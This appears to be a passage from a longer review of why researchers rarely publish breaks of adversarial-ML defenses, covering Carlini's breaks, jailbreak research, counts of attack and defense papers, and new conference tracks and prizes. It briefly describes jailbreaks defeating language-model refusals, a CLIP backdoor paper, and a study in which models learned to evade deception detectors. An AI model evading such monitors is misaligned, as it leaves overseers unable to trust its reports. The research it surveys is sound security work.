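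Carlini ended his account of Sabre by offering to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense against adversarial examples accepted at one of the four main security conferences, if they sent him the attack before he posted his own. He excluded machine learning conferences because, he said, they accepted too many such defenses. He added that he would probably still pay if someone broke the defense after him, provided the work was careful.

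### Was skill scarce?

In the same post, Carlini wrote that when the field was small, few people could break a defense and even fewer wanted to. By 2024 he thought that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could break these defenses, and he was surprised that dozens of them weren't racing to do it. He told Labenz that he no longer considered himself uniquely talented and that learning to attack mostly took practice and discipline.

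A shortage of skilled people explains the early years well, because the breaks of 2016 to 2018 needed new techniques and few researchers knew both neural networks and security. It is a poor explanation for the Sabre break, which took a one-line change using a technique that Carlini and his co-authors had published six years earlier.

But experience still gives the specialist a large advantage. When Carlini meets a new defense, he goes through the defenses he has already broken and asks which pattern it fits. He said he wasn't "developing new science" when he did this. Suppose a newcomer needs three weeks for a first break and a specialist needs an afternoon. If each gets the same short preprint out of it, the specialist has much more reason to do the work. Poor rewards and scarce skill are hard to separate as explanations, because people are unlikely to spend months learning a skill that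 brings little reward.

Training in computer security also seems to have mattered. Carlini came to machine learning with years of practice finding flaws in other people's systems. In the early 2010s he reported roughly a hundred flaws in web applications to their developers. For his first research paper, he, Wagner and another co-author reviewed 100 browser extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. In 2014 he and Wagner broke two defenses for ordinary software in a paper at USENIX Security, and another paper on the weaknesses of such defenses followed in 2015. He had therefore learned early that a leading conference would publish this kind of work, although the 2014 paper also introduced three new attack methods. A student whose supervisor had only proposed defenses would have had less reason to expect this.

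Security expertise alone hasn't solved the problem, however. The two papers with impossible figures passed review at a leading security conference. Carlini thought their reviewers were either unable to judge the evaluations or too overworked to do it properly.

### Employers, disputes and credit

A researcher in industry may not have to make every paper look novel. While working at Google from 2018 to 2025, Carlini released his notes on trapdoors, AI-Guardian and Sabre without publishing them at conferences. A doctoral student who spent the same weeks on notes might finish with too few accepted papers to get a job. Companies also pay red teams to attack their own products, a job that universities rarely offer. Carlini told Labenz that companies do this because attacking takes different skills and incentives from building.

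But this explains only the later breaks, because Carlini was still a doctoral student, or had only just finished, when he and his co-authors broke the first 25 defenses in the table. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that Google had since made it considerably harder to get papers approved, and that he could write his only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say".

Another drawback of breaking defenses is conflict with the people who propose them. Ben Zhao, a computer science professor at the University of Chicago whose group has published several defenses that Carlini broke, criticized him in June 2024 on a public chat server with 15,000 members. According to Carlini, Zhao thinks Carlini doesn't care about improving security. The most recent defense in dispute was Glaze, which lets artists make small changes to their pictures before posting them online so that AI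 models learn poorly from them.

Publishing an attack on Glaze could hurt artists who had relied on it, but Carlini argued that delay would hurt more of them. He gives companies time to fix flaws in their own websites because they can fix them, and he once gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw in ChatGPT. But Glaze has the same weakness as the tools against facial recognition, because artists can't alter pictures that other people have already downloaded. Each day of delay would therefore have led more artists to post pictures that Glaze couldn't protect. His group did send Zhao's group a draft to check for errors.

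Carlini names Zhao partly because Zhao is a full professor with tenure. A student who broke one of Zhao's defenses would be in a weaker position, because a senior researcher may later review the student's papers or advise a hiring committee. There is no evidence that Zhao has used his position to retaliate, but the fear of it could still discourage people. Carlini says that several people he respects tried to talk even him out of writing about Sabre.

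Researchers can also expect little credit for breaking a defense, and Carlini may have reduced it further without meaning to. He told Labenz that he enjoys this work and "will do before other people get to it", so other people do it less. Someone who spends a month on a newly accepted defense may find that he has already posted a break, and a second one would be hard to present as new. The dinner offer reduces this risk a little, since Carlini would have preferred someone else to break the defense first. In 2018 he had helped organize a contest with much larger rewards, in which defenders submitted models and attackers competed for a share of a prize pool by finding images that fooled the models.

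People who can break defenses also have other things to work on. Carlini said that in 2024 he had written perhaps two papers mainly about breaking a particular defense. In May of that year he described adversarial machine learning as having something like a mid-life crisis. Researchers had spent a decade on simplified image problems without solving them, while companies had begun to deploy models that raised harder security problems. A capable newcomer could reasonably decide not to spend even an afternoon breaking another image classifier.

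Low credit, the prospect of an argument and more interesting alternatives therefore fit the situation in 2024 better than a shortage of skill does. It is much harder to say which of them mattered most, because nearly all the testimony comes from Carlini, who is explaining why other people didn't do what he did. He attacks defenses mainly because he finds it fun, and he compares a defense to a puzzle. If people need to enjoy the work that much to do it, better rewards might bring in fewer of them than he hopes. It would be more useful to ask a sample of researchers who had the skill and never tried.

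### What became of the specialists

Breaking defenses didn't hurt Carlini's career. He finished his doctorate in 2018 and went straight to Google Brain, which he called a dream job. When he left seven years later, he could join the AI company Anthropic, start a security nonprofit that several funders were interested in, or apply for a university position. He chose Anthropic, initially for one year, and acknowledged that setting his own terms was a privilege. He was still there in 2026, when Willison, in *12 posts tagged "nicholas-carlini"*, noted reports that he was one of three Anthropic employees meeting the US Commerce Department about export controls on the company's models.

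His co-authors have done well too. Tramèr led the study of thirteen defenses as a doctoral student at Stanford and later became a professor at ETH Zurich.

Carlini's awards give a more detailed picture of what the field rewarded. By mid-2024, his papers had won six best-paper or equivalent prizes at the main conferences in security and machine learning:

| Paper | Venue | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
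| *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | IEEE S&P 2017 | Broke a defense with new attacks |
| *Obfuscated Gradients* | ICML 2018 | Broke seven defenses with new techniques |
| *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* | USENIX Security 2021 | New attack |
| *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* | USENIX Security 2023 | Better way to test privacy methods |
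| *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* | ICML 2024 | New attack |
| *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* | ICML 2024 | Critique of a research practice |

Only his two earliest prizes went to papers that broke defenses. His list shows no award after 2018 for breaking a published defense against adversarial examples, not even for the study that broke thirteen. By then he was known for breaking defenses, but judges were honoring him for new attacks, testing methods and criticism of how researchers use the word "private". A younger researcher who wanted a similar career would have had good reason to write papers like the later ones.

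Luck also played a part. *How to win a best paper award*, daily.dev's summary of an essay by Carlini, lists timing and the choice of committee among the things that matter. According to the summary, many award-winning papers had been rejected several times.

Carlini's success is evidence against the idea that breaking defenses generally harms a career, but it doesn't show how the average person who tried it fared. Of his thirteen co-authors on the papers in the first table, only Wagner and Athalye appear in more than one row. Some of the others, such as Mądry and Dawn Song, were established researchers with plenty of other work. The four students and colleagues who broke four detectors with him in 2022 may have moved on because the work did little for their careers, or because one such paper was enough for them. Finding out would require comparing the later careers of one-time breakers with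 those of people who proposed a single defense in the same years. Even that comparison would miss people who abandoned a break before writing it up.

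## 2023 to 2026: language models, and the opposite claim that attacks are rewarded more

By 2024, when Carlini described adversarial machine learning as having a mid-life crisis, companies were already building products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as how to make a weapon. Researchers have published many jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past these refusals, along with defenses against them.

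Until about 2021, critics mostly objected that the field published too many weak defenses and too few serious tests of them. From 2024, several critics argued that it published too many attacks, that reviewers judged attack papers leniently, and that people who tried to protect models got too little credit.

### The number of papers

Carlini kept a list meant to include every paper on adversarial examples. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. By 1 September 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers, or about eight a day, which is a fifth as many as Carlini had listed.

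These totals are approximate and count attacks and defenses together. They include every paper the classifier scored at 40% or higher, so a few don't belong, such as one about protecting web applications from malicious database commands. Judging by the highest-scoring titles for August 2026, most of the papers propose a new attack or a new defense, and only a few, such as an audit of existing jailbreak defenses, look like breaking papers.

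### Attacks that teach little

Javier Rando, who had worked with Carlini and Tramèr on breaking the tools that protect artists' images, thinks most jailbreak papers are no longer valuable. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay presented at ICLR 2025, he compared this research to the old ImageNet competition, in which teams tried to beat each other's scores.

He distinguishes finding a new weakness, which helps people understand how language models fail, from building a better attack on a known weakness. His typical example of the second is a paper that improves on an existing attack by 5% against the same models. He points out that researchers still test models with an early attack, not its slightly better successors. If the later papers had produced better tools, researchers would presumably have switched.

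In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando treats research on buffer overflows as the example to follow. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, which can let an attacker take control. After a famous early article explained how to exploit the flaw, researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on small variations. The influential work either found fundamentally new ways to exploit it or built protections. The comparison is a little unfair to people who study language models, because programmers understood what caused buffer overflows and could work on the cause, but by Rando's own account nobody knows how to make language models reliably behave as intended.

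His criticism applies to new-attack papers much more than to breaking papers. His first recommendation for jailbreak papers at main conferences is to find a vulnerability in a model or defense that someone claims is robust, which is close to the definition of a breaking paper. But he sees very little contribution in showing that a small change to an attack gets past a patch against it, since such patches don't fix the underlying weakness. Reviewers could easily say the same about a break of a single defense, and even Carlini thought there was nothing to learn from his third break of Sabre.

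The full essay, on the ICLR Blogposts site, includes three replies that Rando had collected from colleagues, whom he doesn't name:

- Researchers can't easily judge the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help. Rando agreed, but still thought essays like his could prompt people to consider newer problems.
- Incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but wanted them to work on more promising problems where possible.
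- Deployed systems are getting harder to jailbreak, so the field may be making progress. He thought most of this came from companies hiding their models inside complex closed systems, and said that people had still broken every system in some way.

The second reply matters most for breaking papers. Breaking defenses takes practice, and writing an unoriginal attack paper is one way to get it. If many people who write such papers go on to test defenses, there may eventually be more breaking papers. Nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

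The small improvements may not be real. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that an attack's success rate depends on the size of the model, the attacker's budget and other settings, and that an unreliable automatic judge can inflate it. A 5% gain could come from any of these.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, checked 72 language-model papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine methodological problems, such as not stating the exact model version used. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems found in them. About half of the papers dealt with the security of language models, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding software flaws. The study therefore shows that flawed work gets published, but not that attack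 papers are worse than defense papers.

### Zhang's count

In May 2026, Zhang made the numerical case that AI security rewards attacks more than defenses, counting 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers cited in sixteen systematic reviews. He labelled the papers by hand from their titles and the reviews' descriptions, reading the abstract when these weren't enough. He excluded surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no clear main contribution, and counted each paper once even if several reviews cited it.

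The balance depends heavily on where the papers appeared. Zhang's AI group includes the leading computer vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV.

| Venue of the cited papers | Attack papers for each defense paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues (189 attacks, 90 defenses) | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All AI venues (332 attacks, 297 defenses) | 1.12 |
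| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| CVPR | 4.64 |
| ICCV | 10.00 |
| ECCV | 17.00 |

The remaining 123 attacks and 131 defenses were preprints or appeared elsewhere. Zhang concludes that publication norms differ between communities and that security venues favor attacks. Defenses outnumber attacks at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where the complaint about weak defenses began, even though Zhang counts papers that break defenses as attacks.

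Zhang reports that eleven of the sixteen reviews cite more attacks than defenses, although the counts in his appendix give twelve. The median review cites about 1.8 attacks for each defense. But the overall ratio of 1.24 attacks per defense depends heavily on which reviews he included. A review of attacks that don't require seeing inside the model cites 172 attack papers and five defenses, while one on defenses with mathematical guarantees cites 162 defenses and 19 attacks.

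Before Zhang removed duplicates, the sixteen reviews cited 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40 to 1. Leaving out the first of these two reviews lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out the second instead raises it to 1.92. If Zhang had included another review that cited as many attack and defense papers as the second, but different ones, his final count would have been 663 attacks and 680 defenses.

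The ratio also depends on how papers are labelled. Zhang counted tools that protect people from facial recognition as attacks because they work by fooling a model, but someone focused on the people they protect would call them defenses. The review of that subject cites 48 papers that he labelled as attacks, and relabelling them all as defenses would lower the overall ratio to about 1.05.

Zhang also counted the attacks and defenses cited in a second group of surveys. The fifteen for which he could calculate a ratio averaged 2.15 attacks per defense. Averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. A survey with two attacks per defense and another with two defenses per attack average 1.25, even if together they cite equal numbers of each. Zhang's appendix gives both counts for sixteen surveys, including one that he left out of the average. Together, the sixteen cite 641 attack papers and 442 defense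 papers, a ratio of 1.45 to 1.

For language models, the balance of attacks and defenses depends heavily on who writes the survey. Two of Zhang's 2026 surveys cover jailbreaks. One cites 25 attacks and 31 defenses, and the other cites 41 attacks and eight defenses.

### Counts that don't depend on reviews

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, used a more direct method by looking for every paper on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found 88, of which 24 were about defenses. That is about 2.7 attack papers for each defense paper, close to Zhang's ratio for security venues. Because they searched the conferences themselves, their result doesn't depend on which papers a reviewer chose to cite, so the imbalance at security conferences looks real.

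It doesn't hold everywhere. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines controlled by large AI models, lists 58 attacks and 61 defenses. The order in which they appeared is also unexpected:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 30 |
| Defenses | 0 | 3 | 8 | 27 | 23 |

Zhang suggests that in attack-heavy areas defenses tend to come later, in response to attacks. In this field, more defenses than attacks appeared every year from 2023 to 2025. Attacks outnumbered defenses in the first months of 2026, but the cumulative total still included more defenses. One small field can't refute a general pattern, but it shows that attacks don't have to outnumber defenses when a subject is new.

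### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang says novelty is easier to claim for an attack, and gives several other reasons for the imbalance. One is that an attack has to work on only one model under one set of conditions, while reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and against many attackers without greatly reducing the models' performance.

Zhang gives an example from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each device sends only the model changes it computes, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the data from those changes. This works best when a device computes the changes from a single training example. According to Zhang, researchers can publish an attack that depends on such favorable conditions, but they have to show that a defense works in a wider range of more realistic ones.

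Cost is another reason. A laboratory with fairly accessible equipment can extract a neural network by physically measuring the hardware that runs it, while protecting the network may require new hardware. Universities are much better placed to develop these attacks than the defenses against them.

Companies also have little reason to publish their defenses. If many good defenses stay private, too few will appear in print even when plenty of people are working on them. That would explain Zhang's ratio without any bias among reviewers, and it makes the ratio a poor measure of how much defensive work gets done.

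In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) partly blame papers that break defenses for making new ones harder to publish. They say the failures that Athalye and colleagues exposed in 2018 made reviewers suspicious of every new defense. Reviewers now suspect weak testing even without evidence of a flaw, and ask for more experiments than anyone can run during the short review period, so they reject the paper. On this account, breaking defenses discourages researchers from improving them, even if it earns the breakers little credit.

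Eykholt and colleagues think reviewers are much less demanding of attacks than of defenses. They examined a paper from USENIX Security 2023 on fooling a system that looks for suspicious access to patients' records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse with full access to the detection model. Even in the more limited version of the attack, the attacker has to know 30% of a week's access records, or about 24,700 entries. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know roughly 140 of them. An attacker with enough help from the hospital's technical staff to learn the rest could bypass the detector.

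The example is persuasive about that paper. Eykholt and colleagues say its problems are typical, but they give no acceptance rates to show that reviewers treat attacks more leniently. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only 20% of their 88 papers included experiments on real machine learning systems, which supports the point about unrealistic conditions. They also note that an attacker can sometimes easily learn everything about a system, for instance when its developers have published it. A generous threat model is reasonable for such systems.

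Reviewers also seem unlikely to apply a uniformly high standard to defenses, since IEEE S&P accepted defenses with impossible accuracy figures in both 2023 and 2024. Reviewers who are suspicious but can't judge an evaluation could reject sound defenses and accept unsound ones. That would explain why researchers who propose defenses and researchers who break them both feel badly treated.

Zhang considers the objection that researchers may need to map how systems fail before they can protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be healthy. He thinks this explains the surplus in young subjects, but not in adversarial examples or model theft, which people have studied for years. The gap in his data opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, while the field was growing fast. It appears to narrow after 2022, which he attributes to the delay before reviews cite recent papers.

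Another objection is that plenty of defenses exist and the difficulty is getting organizations to use them. Zhang partly agrees, but argues that private engineering work doesn't give the field shared knowledge of what works. He acknowledges that his counts reflect what reviewers chose to cite more than what the field produced and may miss some subjects, and that he doesn't say how to correct the imbalance.

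### Can both claims be true?

Zhang labels both new attacks and breaks of published defenses as attacks, so his thesis and the complaint that breaking defenses goes unrewarded are mostly about different papers.

Papers that break existing defenses are probably a small part of his total. If there was one for every ten defenses, as Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019, about 52 of his 644 attack papers broke defenses. Removing them would leave 592 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.14 to 1. His finding would still hold, but only for new attacks.

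A conference with the following invented figures would give both sides reason to complain.

| Type of paper | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Defense | 180 | 45 | 25% |
| Break of a published defense | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Under Zhang's labels, this conference published 64 attacks and 45 defenses, or 1.42 to 1, and accepted attacks at a higher rate. A researcher who breaks defenses would still have the lowest chance of acceptance. There are only 20 breaking papers, so the combined figure would be about the same whether few or most of them were accepted.

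Counts of published papers are also weak evidence of what reviewers prefer. Suppose a new attack takes three months, a defense takes six, and reviewers accept both at the same rate. Researchers who spend equal time on each will publish twice as many attacks. Even with unbiased reviewers, anyone who needs papers quickly would do better to write attacks. A breaking paper can be even faster for a specialist (Carlini spent only a few hours breaking Sabre), but it depends on someone else having published a defense worth breaking.

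*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent example of a breaking paper. It reported breaking twelve recent defenses for language models, and USENIX Security accepted it for its 2026 conference. Its 14 authors come from several AI companies and universities. Like the 2020 study of thirteen defenses that NeurIPS accepted, it tested many defenses at once and has Carlini and Tramèr among its authors. Its acceptance shows that a leading security conference will publish a large break of language-model defenses, but not how the conference would treat a student's paper that broke only one.

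Zhang would label it an attack paper, and it would slightly strengthen his evidence that security conferences prefer attacks. A defender could also be right to cite it as a reason to spend more on defense, and a critic of the 2018 defenses could be right to cite it as proof that researchers still publish defenses without testing them properly.

Zhang has put his labelled papers online, so another researcher could separate the claims by splitting the attacks into new attacks and breaks of published defenses, then recalculating the ratios for each conference. That would give a much better estimate of how rare breaking papers are at each venue than the 2019 footnote does.

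Calculating acceptance rates requires data on rejected papers, which ICLR provides. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found that clearer writing, earlier submission and settling disagreements among reviewers were all associated with a higher chance of acceptance. A researcher could sort the security papers among these submissions into the three types and compare their acceptance rates, adjusting for these factors. Adjusting for clear writing could matter because experienced researchers may write more clearly and may also write most of the breaking papers.

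The sample would be small, however. ICLR 2022 accepted three papers that broke defenses, which suggests about nine submissions that year, or about 80 over nine conferences at the same rate. With 80 papers, chance could move the acceptance rate by about ten percentage points in either direction. If ICLR accepted 32% of papers overall, a 15% rate for papers that broke defenses would be detectably lower, but a 25% rate probably wouldn't.

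## 2025 to 2026: new conference tracks, prizes and automated attackers

Nobody seems to have measured whether conferences reject papers that break defenses more often than other papers, but some organizers have decided that checking published work deserves more credit. In 2026, NeurIPS added one track for such work and widened another. Researchers have also proposed paying people to break defenses, and AI agents now do some of the checking. Most of these changes concern machine learning as a whole, so it isn't clear that they help someone who breaks one published defense with familiar tools.

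### A proposed track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers showing that a published result is wrong or misleading. They found one critique that had only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track.

They don't expect better reviewing to solve the problem. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and reviewers are mostly unpaid and have a few weeks to judge each paper. Finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes longer. Conferences have no editors who can remove a flawed paper or attach a correction after publication, and they can't make the authors withdraw it.

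Other researchers therefore have to correct the record, but Schaeffer and colleagues think refutations are harder to get past reviewers. Many reviewers don't care about the criticized paper, so they don't care that it is wrong. Less often, a reviewer has ties to the criticized work and opposes the refutation.

The evidence for this indifference is thin, because Schaeffer and colleagues give only one example. A researcher named Kirsch chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies, and he still had to argue forcefully with indifferent reviewers. If his experience is typical, TMLR's generous criteria help breaking papers less than they seem to. The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of the thirteen-defense paper disagreed about its value but weren't indifferent to it, though it is easier to be indifferent to a paper that breaks only one defense.

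NeurIPS has used a track to change incentives before. In 2021 it created one for datasets and benchmarks because, its organizers said, researchers had too little incentive to publish on them there. In 2025 one of the conference's four best paper awards went to a paper from that track. Work published outside the main track can therefore earn as much credit as work in it, although a new dataset is useful to many more people than a paper showing that a defense fails.

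Schaeffer and colleagues chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. Their examples include Carlini and Wagner's 2017 note that broke MagNet and one other defense, and the break of the ICLR 2018 defenses by Athalye and colleagues. Sabre, the IEEE S&P defense with an impossible accuracy figure, shows the difference. Rerunning the original test code would probably have produced the same figure, and a reproducibility study could have reported that as a success.

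The track would also accept researchers' criticisms of their own papers. This would partly answer Carlini's complaint that people who break their own defenses have nothing to publish. But the track would cover only published research, so a researcher who breaks their own defense before submitting it would not benefit.

The proposed review criteria could still exclude many breaks. Reviewers would ask whether a submission is rigorous, addresses a central claim, and helps future research. They would also consider how influential the criticized work is and how much the refutation changes what people believe. *Obfuscated Gradients* would do well on these criteria. A note that breaks one little-known defense would do badly, because few people relied on the defense and specialists expected it to fail. Organizers have to ration space, but judging breaks by influence and changed beliefs would bring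 back one of the objections that reviewers already raise in the main track.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections:

- **The main tracks already accept important refutations.** They give the example of Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that many reinforcement learning algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed, and won an award for it. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are often harder to get through review.
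- **The track would attract petty or hostile submissions.** They would require a professional tone and let the original authors respond.
- **Refutations can be wrong too.** Their example is the attack on the defense that combines predictions at several image resolutions. The attackers later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion with the original authors.

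The last objection is the most serious for adversarial machine learning, because the reviewers of a refutation would be as short of time as the reviewers who accepted the flawed defense. However, an attack is easier to check than a defense if the attackers release the images that fooled the model.

NeurIPS has not adopted the proposal for 2026. Its list of calls for papers includes the main track, evaluations and datasets, position papers and reproducibility, but not refutations.

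### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026

Of everything at NeurIPS, the reproducibility track comes closest to the proposal. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR in 2018 as an experiment in which volunteers picked a published paper and tried to repeat its results. Students did much of the early work, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around it. The organizers soon found that the most useful reports tested how far a paper's claims held instead of just repeating its experiments.

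In its post about the track, NeurIPS acknowledges that "the ML community's standard metric of novelty" does not easily reward replication studies, because they offer no new model design, record score or dataset. A breaking paper that uses only known attacks also lacks all three. To give researchers more credit, the organizers first published the reports in ReScience, a journal for replications, and moved to TMLR in 2023. They held their first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025 and gained an official track at NeurIPS 2026, which runs from 6 to 13 December.

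NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets out the route:

1. A researcher submits the paper to TMLR, whose reviewers judge it by the journal's usual criteria.
2. TMLR must accept it, with no more than minor revisions, between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026.
3. The challenge's committee briefly checks that the paper fits the track and decides whether the authors will give a talk or present a poster.
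4. The authors present the paper at the conference in Sydney.

TMLR reviews the submissions and does not require a new method, so they do not have to meet the novelty standard of a conference's main track. The organizers also promise to value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

A researcher who breaks a defense could fit the work into this format. Suppose a defense has a published robust accuracy of 55%. The researcher reruns the original tests and gets 54%, then designs an adaptive attack that reduces the figure to 3%. The first result replicates the published experiment, and the second shows that the claim fails under a stronger test. The organizers welcome studies that test the limits of a claim, so both parts seem to belong, provided reproducibility remains the paper's central subject.

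The main obstacle is that submissions must concern papers published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences and journals. None of the five single-defense breaks compared earlier (distillation, trapdoors, dataset condensation, AI-Guardian and Sabre) would qualify, because all five targets appeared before 2025. Four of the targets also appeared at security venues, which the rule seems to exclude regardless of date. Someone who breaks a future defense from IEEE S&P could still publish in TMLR, but apparently could not present the paper in this track.

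The track also gives authors less credit than its official NeurIPS status suggests. The papers appear in TMLR rather than in the NeurIPS proceedings, and their authors can present them only in Sydney, although the conference also meets in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS describes the arrangement as an experiment, so a student who starts a long project now can't be sure the track will still exist when the project is finished.

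The organizers were due to notify authors on 7 October 2026. The accepted papers will be the first direct evidence of whether the reproducibility track attracts breaks of published defenses. On 15 October NeurIPS (2026) announced 88 journal papers that their authors will present at the conference, 64 of them from TMLR. Judging by the titles in the full list, at least two propose defenses and none appears to break a published one. One of the two detects training data that an attacker has tampered with, and the other detects malicious inputs to models that process both images and text. This is weak, indirect evidence, because authors can't present the same paper in both tracks and would probably have sent a break to the reproducibility track.

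The track's committee also looks for TMLR's reproducibility certification. In its digest of 7 June, TMLR (2026) announced this certification for "Towards Representation Backdoor on CLIP via Concept Confusion". CLIP is a model that links images with text, and a backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training. Judging by its title, the paper appears to present a new attack rather than test someone else's defense. If so, the certification, which is meant to encourage people to check published work, can also go to a paper that presents a new attack.

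### Papers about evaluation, and the 2026 awards

NeurIPS changed a second track in 2026, renaming Datasets and Benchmarks to Evaluations and Datasets. The organizers now treat testing AI systems as a research subject in its own right. Their definition of evaluation includes audits and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and they tell authors that a submission need not "beat a baseline". In the call for papers, they invite negative results, critical analyses and stress tests of earlier evaluations.

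This track offers more credit than the reproducibility track. Accepted papers appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, and the organizers aim to review them as strictly as main-track papers. The call doesn't limit when or where the work under examination was published, so a paper could examine a defense from a security conference.

Every defense paper contains an evaluation, and a break usually shows that the evaluation was wrong. But authors submitting to the track must explain how their work improves the evaluation of AI systems. Suppose two researchers had each broken Sabre with the same attack. If the first reports only that Sabre's accuracy falls to 0%, a reviewer could reject the paper for being about one defense. The second paper clearly belongs in the track if it explains that the original test used an approximate gradient although the exact one was available, then looks for the same mistake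 in twenty other papers.

Authors also have to choose between this track and the main track's category for negative results, which sets a high bar for originality. NeurIPS advises submitting a surprising negative result to the main track if it was demonstrated without empirical evaluations. Most breaks rest on experiments, so this advice seems to direct them to Evaluations and Datasets. That would help their authors, who would not have to show that the failure of another defense contradicts what most people believe.

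In 2018, ICML gave one of its two best paper awards to a paper that broke defenses. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) lists two outstanding papers and five honorable mentions from the main track, and describes none of them as breaking a published defense.

One of the honorable mentions, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, comes close. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues trained language models against detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Some models learned to evade the detectors, and the researchers categorized how they did it. They also found training settings that reduced the problem, whereas most breaking papers offer no remedy. They were studying a risky way of training models more than overturning a published claim.

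Critical work can still win awards. One of the two outstanding papers, *The Flexibility Trap* by Zanlin Ni and colleagues, challenges a supposed strength of a newer kind of language model, the ability to generate the words of an answer in any order. It shows that this freedom makes the models' answers to reasoning problems less varied, and it proposes a simpler training method. Like the prize-winning breaks of 2017 and 2018, the paper combines an unwelcome finding with a technique that other people can use.

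The ICML chairs used reviewers' scores and nominations to choose 53 candidates from eight subject areas, then cut them to 22 before a separate committee picked the winners. The criteria included likely longevity and interest beyond a small specialty. A paper that breaks one defense does badly on both, because people stop needing it once they stop using the defense.

The absence of breaking papers from one year's awards proves little, though. ICML accepted at least 2,226 papers in 2026, so a paper chosen at random had at most about one chance in 300 of being among the seven honored. Even if ten of the accepted papers broke defenses, they would be expected to win no more than about 0.03 awards in total. BestHub's *ICLR 2026 Award Winners* lists work on the theory of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and on testing language models in longer conversations. This at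 least suggests that award committees take evaluation seriously.

### Paying people to break defenses

Prize money could reward researchers for breaking a defense even if no reviewer found the attack interesting. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on this idea. Defenders would submit a model that looks at a picture and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would receive the model and its code, and could submit any picture, not just a slightly altered one. The defense would be broken if every human judge agreed that the picture showed a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle".

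A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so each defense also had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. It also had to withstand every picture used in a successful attack in earlier rounds. The organizers planned to publish new attacks each week so that attackers and defenders could learn from one another much faster than through conference papers.

Half of the prize pool would go to the first defense to survive for 90 days after the organizers offered a prize for breaking it. The other half would fund these small prizes, each going to the first team to break the defense or split among teams that succeeded in the same week. Carlini and his five co-authors were ineligible because they were organizers.

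These rules reward breaking defenses in a way that conferences don't. The organizers said they wanted to avoid defenses that were "not novel", but they didn't ask attackers for novelty. A ten-year-old technique would earn as much as a new one, and so would a picture found by trial and error. The organizers also preferred to put prizes on defenses that had passed peer review, and were willing to include a prominent conference defense even if it was hard to run. That would have paid people to test work that reviewers had already accepted.

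Under another rule, defenders shared the cost of testing. A team could put up the prize for breaking its own defense, and would get the money back if nobody succeeded. If the prize were $1,000, a team whose defense had a 90% chance of failing would lose $900 on average, while a team with a 10% chance would lose $100. A team's willingness to pay would therefore show how much it trusted its own defense, whereas submitting a defense to a conference carries no comparable penalty.

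The payments favored specialists, however. The organizers had not yet decided the size of the pool, but if it were $100,000 and attackers broke 50 defenses, the average prize would be $2,000. That is good pay for a specialist who needs an afternoon, but poor pay for a newcomer who needs three weeks. A contest like this could attract more attempts from people who already know how to break defenses without training many new attackers.

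An attacker could also win a prize without contradicting the paper that proposed the defense. Most such papers claim only that the defense resists small changes to each pixel, and an attacker might win with a photograph of a bicycle taken from an odd angle, which falls outside that claim.

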